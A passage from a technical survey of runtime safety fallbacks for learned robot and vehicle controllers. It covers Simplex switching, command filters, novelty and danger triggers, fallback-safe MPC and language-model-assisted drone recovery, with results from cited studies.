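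The second case study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a large circle. The main controller flew each one straight ahead, which would have brought them all together at the centre. The backup used neural networks that compress a large table of collision-avoidance advice, which researchers had mostly analysed for only two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

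With four aircraft, both the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were safe. The networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, and Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,600 feet apart. The smaller distance meant shorter detours, because the module intervened only as much as the separation rule required.

A margin of half a foot is meaningful only in a simulation whose model is exact. Computing time is another obstacle, because the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, checking a 30-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about eight seconds, but the system made a decision every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe during the delay, but the main controller would rarely be in charge. By contrast, a reachability check that allowed for disturbances took about two milliseconds for the seven robots.

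### Switching controllers or adjusting commands

A Simplex system either carries out the policy's command or replaces it. A command filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. Hobbs and colleagues describe active set invariance filters, a family of command filters that solve a small optimisation problem at every step. The problem's constraints keep the system in a safe set, often using a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set.

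Suppose the car is 16 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A Simplex system would brake at the full 4 m/s². A filter would brake at about 1.1 m/s² for the next half-second, just enough that the car can still stop in time. The filter gives a smoother ride and leaves the policy more influence.

However, a filter depends on solving its optimisation problem in time. Mehmood and colleagues point out that the system may become unsafe if the problem has no solution at some step or the software fails to find a good one. There is also less reason to stay close to the policy's command in an unfamiliar situation. A filter could keep a delivery robot from hitting anything while the policy steered it in the wrong direction, whereas a backup controller could stop it or take it home.

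### Tests with learned policies

Simplex is still a common proposal for controlling new kinds of learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes it as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large pre-trained models. Experiments with policies trained by reinforcement learning are smaller in scale.

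In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied this architecture to a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path, as it would on a pavement two metres wide. The backup used a simple geometric rule to steer back to the path at no more than 0.5 m/s. To find where it was reliable, they simulated it from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs. Among the starting states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They subtracted the 0.05 metres that the robot could travel in one control step and set the limit for switching to the backup at 0.631 metres.

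They tested a fully trained policy and one whose training they had deliberately cut short. These are the results on a course with square corners, with 30 simulated runs for each controller:

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained policy | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained policy with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained policy | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
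| Fully trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept both policies within the one-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But on this course the combined system strayed further from the path than the backup alone and was hardly faster, partly because the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. On a gently curving course, the fully trained policy with Simplex averaged 0.543 m/s, about 9% faster than the backup.

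Under Simplex, the undertrained policy deviated by up to 0.936 metres, well above the 0.681 metres the simulations had predicted as the worst case. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the random paths did not include. The robot stayed within its limit only because there was room to spare. A safe set estimated from simulations can therefore have the same weakness as a learned policy, since it may not hold in situations the simulations left out.

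In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used a backup that is easier to analyse, the linear-quadratic regulator. This standard controller calculates its command by multiplying each deviation from balance by a fixed number. The learned policies balanced simulated pendulums and hovering drones, choosing both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Before each command took effect, a safety layer predicted one step ahead, such as how far the pendulum would tilt. If the prediction passed a limit, the regulator took over for that step.

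Haroon and colleagues also trained comparison policies that received a penalty for breaking the same rule but had no override. On a drone moving in two dimensions, these policies broke the rule in up to 35% of cases. With the override, the rate was zero on every system by design, because the safety layer replaces every command that breaks the rule. Policies trained with the override could also hold their commands 1.27 to 1.84 times longer than policies trained without it, while staying closer to balance on the two more complex of the three systems.

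For the three simpler systems, Haroon and colleagues proved that, in a linear approximation of the system's motion, each step of the backup controller reduces a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from balance. This measure can fall while one part of the state, such as the tilt, briefly grows, so the proof does not ensure that the tilt stays within its limit.

Even this guarantee fails for a more realistic drone with 12 state variables. The backup updates its command every 0.04 seconds, which is too slow to stabilise the drone, so some deviations would grow by about 19% with each update. The learned policy never triggered the backup in the reported tests, even when the drone's mass was 30% higher or lower than expected. The tests are therefore evidence that the policy flew well, but they do not show whether the backup could have recovered the drone after a mistake by the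 policy.

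## Should unfamiliarity or predicted danger trigger the fallback?

The monitors for video streaming and power grids switch to their fallback when they detect novelty, while Simplex systems usually switch when they predict danger. Novelty and danger often occur together because policies fail more in unfamiliar conditions, but each trigger makes mistakes that the other avoids.

### Four cases

For the delivery robot, the possible situations look like this:

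| Situation | Example | Novelty trigger | Danger trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | A dry, empty pavement | No alarm, apart from the odd false one | No alarm |
| Familiar and dangerous | A child runs out in front, as children often did in training | Misses it | Raises an alarm |
| Novel and harmless | Confetti all over the pavement | False alarm | No alarm |
| Novel and dangerous | Black ice | Raises an alarm if the score reflects the lost grip | Misses it if the forecast assumes normal grip |

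The car industry has a similar grid. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and its goal is to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. The standard gives no method for measuring the size of that set. "Known" also differs from "familiar", because a car's engineers may know about black ice even if its policy has never trained on it.

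### The case for predicted danger

A trigger based on predicted danger can avoid firing on harmless novelty because its forecast depends on only a few quantities. For example, whether a car can stop before a wall depends on its speed, its distance from the wall and its brakes. A mural on the wall changes the camera images but none of these quantities, so the forecast stays the same, while a novelty score might jump. The forecast also catches the policy's mistakes in familiar surroundings, such as accelerating towards an ordinary grey wall.

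With a correct model, the forecast supports a proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an approach that aims for driving rules so precise that obeying them guarantees, as a mathematical theorem, that a car avoids collisions. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a simpler example, a train that must not pass a point *e* on its track. The train has position *x* and speed *v*, can accelerate at *A* or brake at *B*, and receives a new command at least every *T* seconds. A shield, which is a program that overrides unsafe commands, lets the policy accelerate only if

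x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after it accelerates for one control period. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop. Engineers can use proof-checking software to prove that a train that starts with enough room never passes *e*, whatever actions its policy outputs. The 20.4-metre switching distance for the car in the previous section comes from the same formula.

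### What the proof leaves out

The proof holds only if the train's brakes deliver *B* and its estimates of *x* and *v* are correct. If the train is three metres further along than its sensors indicate, it may overshoot its stopping point by three metres.

Real vehicles have many more such quantities. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined proofs about safe following distances and found that the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the surroundings complicate them. Assuming the worst about everything can make a car much more cautious, and in some situations no guarantee is possible. They propose splitting the operational design domain into small parts and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which part it is in, which a novelty detector could help determine.

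To protect a proof, such a detector should look for departures from the proof's assumptions, which may be quite different from departures from the policy's training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's design domain, so the car's safety claims no longer apply. A rare European sign may be unfamiliar to the network but is still inside the domain.

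When the danger forecast itself comes from a neural network, novelty causes a further problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) criticise systems that train a network to predict failures and switch to a hand-designed controller when it predicts one. Such a network has no basis for judging a completely new kind of input, so it may classify a dangerous place as safe. Disagreement among several networks is more likely to reveal that none of them knows. (Kahn and colleagues used this disagreement to make their robots slow down.)

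Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a danger trigger can miss a hazard absent from the training data. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, on images of a simple simulated car. The training data left out any entry into one of the two forbidden zones. When they had the model predict a path into that zone, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A danger trigger based on this prediction would have let the simulated car drive in.

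### A car with half its braking force

Suppose the car from the previous section is again approaching a wall at 10 m/s. Its backup controller is supposed to brake at 4 m/s², but a leak has halved the braking force, so the car slows at only 2 m/s².

The danger trigger fails first. The module switches to the backup 20.4 metres from the wall, as the proof requires, but stopping from 10 m/s now takes 25 metres, so the car hits the wall at about 4.3 m/s. If the formula had used the true braking force, the module would have switched at 35.5 metres.

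Whether a novelty trigger does better depends on its score:

- A score based on camera images stays low, because the road and the wall look normal.
- Disagreement among learned models may also stay low. If all of them learned from cars with good brakes, they can agree on the same wrong stopping distance.
- Prediction error reveals the fault, but only after the car has braked. If the car slowed at a junction a minute earlier, expecting 1 m/s² and getting 0.5, the alarm comes in good time. If the emergency is the first use of the brakes, the car is already 4.6 metres short of the room it needs.

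An early alarm is still not enough, because the backup uses the same weak brakes and would start braking at the same wrong distance. The car has to drive more slowly or correct its model.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues designed their shield to make this correction. In a second version of the train example, a command *u* produces an actual acceleration of *θu + φ*, where *θ* and *φ* are unknown. The shield keeps limits on both numbers and plans for the weakest braking those limits allow. As noisy measurements of the train's acceleration arrive, it narrows the limits using statistical rules that the engineers have proved sound.

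The method would work roughly like this for the car's brakes. If the shield starts with only a guarantee that the brakes deliver at least 40% of their rated force, the backup must take control 43.1 metres from the wall. If measurements then show at least 95%, the distance falls to 21.2 metres. For the car with the leak, they might show at least 48%, which gives 36.8 metres. The car could stop in time in each case, but until it has tested its brakes, it has to leave about twice the room that a car with sound brakes needs.

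The proof now covers a range of possible brakes instead of one, but it still assumes that the brakes don't change. Koopman and colleagues single out changes during hard braking as especially difficult. Brakes that fade as they heat up would be one example.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-written formula with a learned model that predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. The model refits the weights to recent experience as the agent moves, so weaker brakes or a slippery floor would soon change the predictions. The shield samples several actions from the learned policy and discards those whose predicted outcome comes too close to danger, with a safety margin based on the model's errors. In simulated tests with friction and similar properties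 outside the training range, this reduced safety violations compared with other methods. The theoretical bound on the average rate of violations depends on the prediction error, so it is weakest just after a change, before the model has adjusted.

Another approach keeps the original guarantee but checks whether it still applies. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) does this for a drone learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. As in Simplex, a safe action replaces the policy's command in critical states. The system also uses a statistical model and flight data to assess whether the guarantee behind that action still holds.

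### Raising an alarm only for novelty that matters

Another way to combine the triggers is to require a second sign of trouble before a novelty alarm counts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. Three tasks were simulated and two were real. The policies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

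The first sign is a novelty score computed from the policy's own internal summary of the camera images, so details that the policy disregards should have less effect. The second is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. At each decision, the monitor samples many possible action sequences and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy rather than variance because a competent policy may pass an obstacle on either side. With entropy, two tight clusters of actions count as confident, and only a diffuse spread counts as uncertain. The monitor sums each score over recent steps and compares the total with a threshold.

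Römer and colleagues compared an alarm that needs both signs with one that needs either, using two kinds of threshold:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Varies with time | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign | Varies with time | 100% | 95% |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% |

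Requiring both signs prevents many false alarms, but it also misses some failures and gives later warnings. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either sign where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive. They chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps based on performance on these same tasks, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The combined alarm still misses cases where the policy is confident but wrong. It would probably not help the car with weak brakes, because the images look familiar and nothing in them would make the policy uncertain.

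### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Seo and colleagues build novelty into the danger forecast itself. Their safety filter works in five steps:

1. A world model compresses the robot's observations into a list of numbers and predicts how they will change after each action.
2. A classifier gives each predicted state a safety margin, which is negative if it shows a known failure, such as a toppled block.
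3. Several additional networks predict the same change. Their disagreement gives the epistemic uncertainty *u*, separated from ordinary randomness.
4. The filter replaces the margin with the smaller of two numbers, the original margin and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state shows a known failure or if *u* exceeds the threshold ε. (Conformal calibration sets ε.)
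5. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It also trains a fallback policy to act that way.

During operation, the fallback policy takes over if the proposed action would lead to a state where this lowest margin is near or below zero.

An ordinary novelty trigger activates only once the robot is somewhere unfamiliar. This filter treats unfamiliar states as off-limits, so it also avoids states from which the robot could no longer avoid entering them. In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained no failures, but the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold ε by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states, so the result depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

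In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Its policy had learned by reinforcement learning. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
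| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting epistemic uncertainty as a failure cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but the filter overrode about five times as many actions. The version in the last row, which did not separate epistemic uncertainty from ordinary randomness, failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

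A failure rate of one in five is not a guarantee, and Seo and colleagues do not claim one. Their method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. A brake leak would violate the second assumption. The networks might still agree on a prediction that was correct before the leak, so *u* would stay low.

### Dangers that no camera can see

A robot may also face a danger that is neither new nor visible. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* by giving a real robot arm two kitchen tasks. In one, it held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. In the other, it had to tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice without spilling anything. The fallback for the wax task was trained with reinforcement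 learning, but the policies under test were not.

With only a colour camera, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. Simple accuracy would have hidden the problem because most of the images were safe. A classifier that saw only colour images correctly labelled 87% of them as overheated or safe, but its accuracy was 63% when the two classes counted equally.

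A novelty trigger would help little here, because the training data included both overheated wax and full bottles. For the wax, Kim and colleagues supplied the missing information by training a new world model to predict thermal images from colour ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera, though often earlier than necessary.

For the rice, the researchers lowered the camera-only model's alarm threshold to 2% because the model had given a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused spills. They aimed to miss about 12% of spills. For a model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper, a threshold of 24% met the same target. With either model, the robot poured from a full bottle in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only model stopped the robot in 41 of 50 trials and the model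 with touch stopped it in 20. A lower threshold can compensate for poor information, but it also stops the robot from doing much of its ordinary work.

### Setting the threshold where the policy does badly

Zhang's grid controller still uses a novelty trigger but ties it to harm. The novelty score is based on the outcome of the chosen action rather than how the observation looks, and Zhang sets the threshold using states where the policy would perform badly.

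Zhang calibrates the threshold in simulation by comparing the learned policy with a near-ideal reference policy on separate test states, which include surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and price spikes. Zhang keeps only the states where the learned policy earns much less reward or breaks the network's limits much more than the reference policy, then sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of their scores, so that 90% of them would trigger the fallback. This directly limits misses, whereas a threshold based on normal operation limits false alarms.

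Zhang's results are good evidence that novelty and harm are different. On a simulated network with 907 connection points, the score from Zhang's controller separated unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the number of models. Four standard novelty scores did almost as well, at about 0.97 to 0.98, but they were poor at ranking the unfamiliar episodes by harm. The rank correlation between score and lost reward, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.61 for Zhang's score and between −0.16 and −0.22 for the others. The correlation with broken network limits was 0.46 for Zhang's score and 0.04 to 0.11 for the others.

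With the threshold at the 10th percentile, the optimisation program took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess violations of network limits in critical states and 90.7% of the lost reward. At the 20th percentile, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess violations. Choosing the same share of episodes at random would be expected to remove at most about 76% and 62% of the excess, so the score does select the worst episodes for the fallback. However, at both thresholds the program replaced the learned policy in most of the episodes that the policy was meant to handle.

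The method also needs examples of harm in advance. Zhang created them by simulating known kinds of trouble, and a threshold set using these examples may not suit other kinds. The optimisation program relies on a model of the network, so if ageing cables have changed the network's electrical properties, it may calculate settings that would have been safe only before the change.

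## How can a fallback stay available when perception fails?

A fallback needs information about the world, and the novelty that triggers it may have corrupted that information. If fog confuses the camera that a drone uses to find its position, the drone can't rely on the same camera to land. Most of the backup controllers described so far need to know the system's state. When perception fails, the fallback has to use the sensors that still work, such as a speedometer or inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration.

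These sensors can rarely replace a camera. They may keep a drone level, but they can't detect a tree. The controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore plans the fallback while the camera still works. It avoids any state from which the machine could not reach safety without the camera.

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. The learned component here is a network that interprets camera images, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. However, the planner could also filter a learned policy's commands.

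### Planning before the failure

Engineers first define three things:

- The **error bound** is the largest error in the network's estimates that still counts as reliable.
- The **recovery set** contains states in which the machine can stay safe without the failed component. For a drone, these might be all the states in which it has landed in a field.
- The **recovery policy** keeps the machine in the recovery set using only the remaining sensors. For the landed drone, it simply leaves the motors off.

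In symbols, if the state x is in the recovery set R, then the next state f(x, π(y), w) is also in R. Here y is what the remaining sensors measure, π is the recovery policy, and w is any disturbance within known limits, such as wind. (A Simplex system's recoverable set is different, because its backup controller can usually rely on working sensors.)

The controller then repeats these steps:

1. The network estimates the machine's state from the camera images.
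2. The controller makes a nominal plan, which heads for the goal, and a fallback plan, which leads to the recovery set using only the remaining sensors. The fallback plan has to work for every true state within the error bound and for every allowed disturbance.
3. Both plans must begin with the same command. The controller carries out this command and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
4. If the runtime monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller ignores the new estimate and follows the stored plan. Once the plan has brought the machine into the recovery set, the recovery policy takes over.

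In the earlier example, a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its camera measures the distance to within 1 metre and reads 22 metres, so the wall is at least 21 metres away. The nominal plan is to accelerate for half a second, and the fallback plan is to accelerate for half a second and then brake to a standstill. The fallback needs 20.4 metres, so the controller allows the acceleration. If low sun then blinds the camera, the car brakes and stops at least 0.6 metres from the wall. It can do this without a new distance measurement because the controller checked half a second earlier that there was enough room to stop.

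The stored fallback plan stays valid because it shares its first command with the nominal plan. If the nominal plan had accelerated while the fallback plan began by braking, the car would now be faster and closer to the wall than the fallback plan assumed. Black-Box Simplex also stores a checked plan, but Fallback-Safe MPC restricts its fallback plan to sensors that will still work after the failure.

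### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if a suitable pair of plans exists at the first step and no alarm sounds at that step, a suitable pair will exist at every step until an alarm sounds. The machine also stays within its safety limits before and after the alarm. As in Black-Box Simplex, the controller can always reuse the rest of its stored plan, here with one step of the recovery policy added at the end.

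The proof depends on four main assumptions:

- The estimation error stays within the bound at every step before the alarm.
- The model of the machine's motion is correct, and disturbances stay within their limits.
- The remaining sensors stay accurate.
- The recovery policy keeps the machine in the recovery set. While perception is reliable, this must also hold for the estimated state, which may differ slightly from the true one.

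The first assumption fails if the monitor misses a perception failure. The car's camera might read 22 metres when the wall is 18 metres away, and the stored plan would then end in a crash. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate their monitor on recorded runs to limit the probability of a miss.

Novelty can also break the third assumption. If a delivery robot's wheels lock on ice, a speedometer that counts wheel turns will read zero while the robot is still sliding. Hodge and colleagues list other causes of unfamiliar data that are not specific to cameras, such as worn sensor mountings that vibrate and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. Engineers therefore need to check which sensors a given kind of novelty could affect at the same time.

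### Simulated drones and a taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. The drone's vision system normally estimated its position to within 5 centimetres in each direction, but returned random positions after a failure. Its other sensors still measured its tilt and speed. These tests used a perfect monitor, so they evaluated the planning but not the detection.

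In the first test, the drone's vision failed after 1.5 seconds, while it was landing. Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and made the drone climb away, which it could do without knowing its exact position. A comparison controller that made only one plan and assumed vision would always work crashed the drone into the ground. The recovery set consisted of states above a certain height, where the drone could keep climbing indefinitely, though climbing would only gain time for a real drone.

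In the second test, the drone had to cross a strip two metres wide that represented a busy road. Without vision it could drift out of its permitted airspace, so the fallback was to land on either side of the road. The controller slowed down, kept the near landing zone within reach, and crossed only when it had found a plan for landing on the far side. The comparison controller flew normally and looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, when it could no longer avoid crashing onto the road.

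The third test used X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway at about 5 m/s while staying within 6 metres of the centre line. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, but it had been trained only on 40,000 images of clear mornings. With no fallback and rain starting 20 seconds into each run, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs shown.

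The fallback was to brake to a stop, which required only a measurement of speed. Sinha and colleagues ran tests in which about a third of the runs included conditions such as darkness, rain, snow or blurred images. With the permitted risk of a safety violation set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, and the rest were false alarms. This is a good result for a fallback based on novelty, though the false alarms might be a problem at a busy airport.

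Some robots can keep moving when they lose their vision. *PROOF* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that performs parkour using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. A teacher policy is trained with its view of the surroundings removed at random, so it also learns to move using proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joints and posture. A student network learns from the teacher and estimates how reliably it is interpreting the depth images. When the estimated reliability is low, the robot stops using the images. In experiments, it walked stably when the images were corrupted. However, being able to walk without vision is less useful if the camera fails in the middle of a jump.

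### Setting the error bound

A wide error bound makes the machine more cautious all the time. With a bound of 5 metres instead of 1, the car from the earlier example could accelerate only if its camera read at least 25.4 metres, instead of 21.4. A narrow bound lets the car drive closer to the wall, but small errors will count as perception failures. With a bound of 0.2 metres, a reading of 20.6 metres would be enough, but ordinary camera noise might trigger the fallback repeatedly.

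Some errors also grow while the fallback runs. For the aircraft, Sinha and colleagues bounded the position error at 1.3 metres and the heading error at 7°. Suppose the aircraft needs 20 metres to stop and appears to be exactly on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. A heading error of 7° could take it 2.4 metres sideways as it braked. Adding the position error gives 3.7 metres, within the 6-metre limit. With a heading bound of 15°, the total would be 6.5 metres, so the aircraft would have to taxi more slowly even when perfectly centred.

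The bound should therefore be wide enough to include everyday perception errors, but no wider than the machine can tolerate while the fallback brings it to safety.

### Choosing between fallbacks with a language model

In the road-crossing test, either landing zone was acceptable. In a real city, a roof might be on fire or full of people, so a drone could land there accurately and still cause harm. Engineers can't list every such danger in advance. Large language models contain some information about most of them, but may take several seconds to answer.

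Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system called AESOP to keep a drone safe during that delay. It works in four steps:

1. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor raises an alarm if the embedding is too unlike those from normal flights. On the drone's computer, this takes about 0.05 seconds.
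2. After an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use.
3. While the drone waits, it follows the shared beginning of several recovery plans. These plans stay identical for K time steps, where K is the longest time that the model should take to answer.
4. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its task or follows the chosen plan.

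The controller keeps recovery plans ready before any alarm, and the nominal plan shares their first command, as in Fallback-Safe MPC. The drone usually slows down to keep fallbacks within reach. Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one fallback is always reachable, and that the drone will reach the language model's choice within a fixed time if the model answers in time and chooses a fallback that was available when the alarm sounded. The proof assumes that the drone knows its own state exactly and that no wind disturbs it, so it doesn't cover the perception failures that Fallback-Safe MPC addresses.

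In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP reached the chosen landing area every time. A controller that planned its recovery only after receiving the answer succeeded in 15% of flights. A modified version of Fallback-Safe MPC, which kept recovery plans ready but flew on normally until the answer arrived, succeeded in 23%. The original version would have begun its fallback at the alarm, so the 23% result shows the effect of ignoring the delay, not a flaw in the original design. AESOP's 100% figure follows from the proof, because the simulated model always answered in time. It measures whether the drone reached the chosen area, not whether the choice was sensible.

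Sinha and colleagues also tested a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, the test drone went to a blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding area and hovered. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the language model correctly classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

### Thinking before the alarm

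*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. FORTRESS also finds its own landing spots, whereas AESOP chooses from areas engineers have defined.

During normal operation, FORTRESS uses a model that handles both images and text to find places that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as being near a person or a source of heat. FORTRESS then uses embeddings to measure how close descriptions of known safe scenes come to each danger. It treats a new scene as unsafe if that scene is closer to a danger than nearly all the safe scenes are. This lets it recognize when a combination of objects is unsafe even if each object alone is safe.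 For example, a walking robot in a room under construction treated a person and a ladder as safe separately but avoided a person standing on a ladder.

After an alarm, FORTRESS plans a path to a stored location, avoiding obstacles and unsafe areas. If it finds no path, it tries another location. On a real drone, finding landing spots took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. Both steps were finished before the alarm. After the alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the planning took 1.28 seconds.

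Ganai and colleagues measured how well FORTRESS separated safe from unsafe scenes. They used balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. FORTRESS scored 0.97 on invented descriptions of boat scenes, 0.90 on car scenes and 0.90 on data from the walking robot. Asking a large model about each scene directly scored at most 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87, and took between half a second and three seconds. But FORTRESS's three scores came from three different embedding models. The models that did best on boats and cars scored only 0.73 and 0.66, respectively, on the robot data. An engineer who had to choose one model before deployment might therefore get worse results.

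In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced successful plans for landing a drone on a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP, which could not recognise unsafe areas, sometimes led the drone towards a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another planner kept four metres away from every object it detected, harmless or not, and often found no path at all. FORTRESS failed to find a plan only when something unsafe occupied every roof.

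Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't guarantee that a fallback is within reach before an alarm occurs. Ganai and colleagues prove that once the planner has found a safe path, the drone will follow it safely, but the planner may not find one. Even if it does, a drone that keeps flying at 5 m/s would travel 6.4 metres during the average planning time.

### Price, delay and mistakes

Keeping a fallback available restricts a machine even if no alarm sounds. The simulated drone had to slow down before the road, and it could cross only because a landing zone was always less than two seconds away. To cross a wide river, it would need a much longer plan, and the range of its possible positions would grow with every extra step. If the wind could carry it into the water, the controller would never let it start crossing. In an example flight without anomalies, AESOP interfered little, but there were several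 landing areas nearby.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a useful way to measure this loss of performance. When its system finds no acceptable action, it tries four fallbacks in order: stopping, backing up to an earlier state, planning again and calling a human operator. The paper argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful. Fallback-Safe MPC restricts the robot even when no alarm sounds, so researchers would also need to report the time lost during those periods.

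The language model's delay limits how much reasoning it can do. In the AESOP tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason step by step, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. The simulated drone, which averaged 2.5 m/s, would cover 47 metres in the time GPT-4 needed. To wait for GPT-4, the drone would have to slow down sharply or keep its recovery plans identical for much longer.

These are the error rates when the models judged anomalies that an air taxi might meet:

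| Model | Dangerous anomalies dismissed | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 48% | 46% |

These figures are out of date because much better models now exist. The underlying problem remains, though, because AESOP's proof covers the drone's flight but not the accuracy of the model's output. If the model classifies a burning roof as harmless, the drone will resume its approach and land there.

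A late answer also breaks AESOP's guarantee. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues set K at 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries. No answer arrived late during the flights, but the researchers didn't specify what the drone should do if one did. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) addresses the related problem of invalid answers. After an alert, a model that interprets images chooses from numbered manoeuvres for a ship, and the ship holds its position if the model's output is invalid. This default can't correct a valid but mistaken choice, and holding position requires working engines and a reliable estimate of where the ship is.

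AESOP and FORTRESS also depend on perception. Both use cameras and object detectors to describe the scene, and in the real drone tests an external motion-capture system tracked the drone's position. They can respond to a strange object that is clearly visible to the camera, but if fog blocked the camera's view, they would lose the information they need to choose a fallback. FORTRESS's stored landing spots might still be usable if the drone knew its position, but it could not detect whether someone had since walked onto the roof.

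## How much should an agent slow down as its uncertainty grows?

AESOP's drone slowed down to keep its landing sites within reach. Slowing can also be a fallback on its own, and unlike a stop or a switch, it can be partial. An agent can cut its speed by a tenth when its uncertainty rises slightly and lose most of its speed when its uncertainty is high.

### What a lower speed buys

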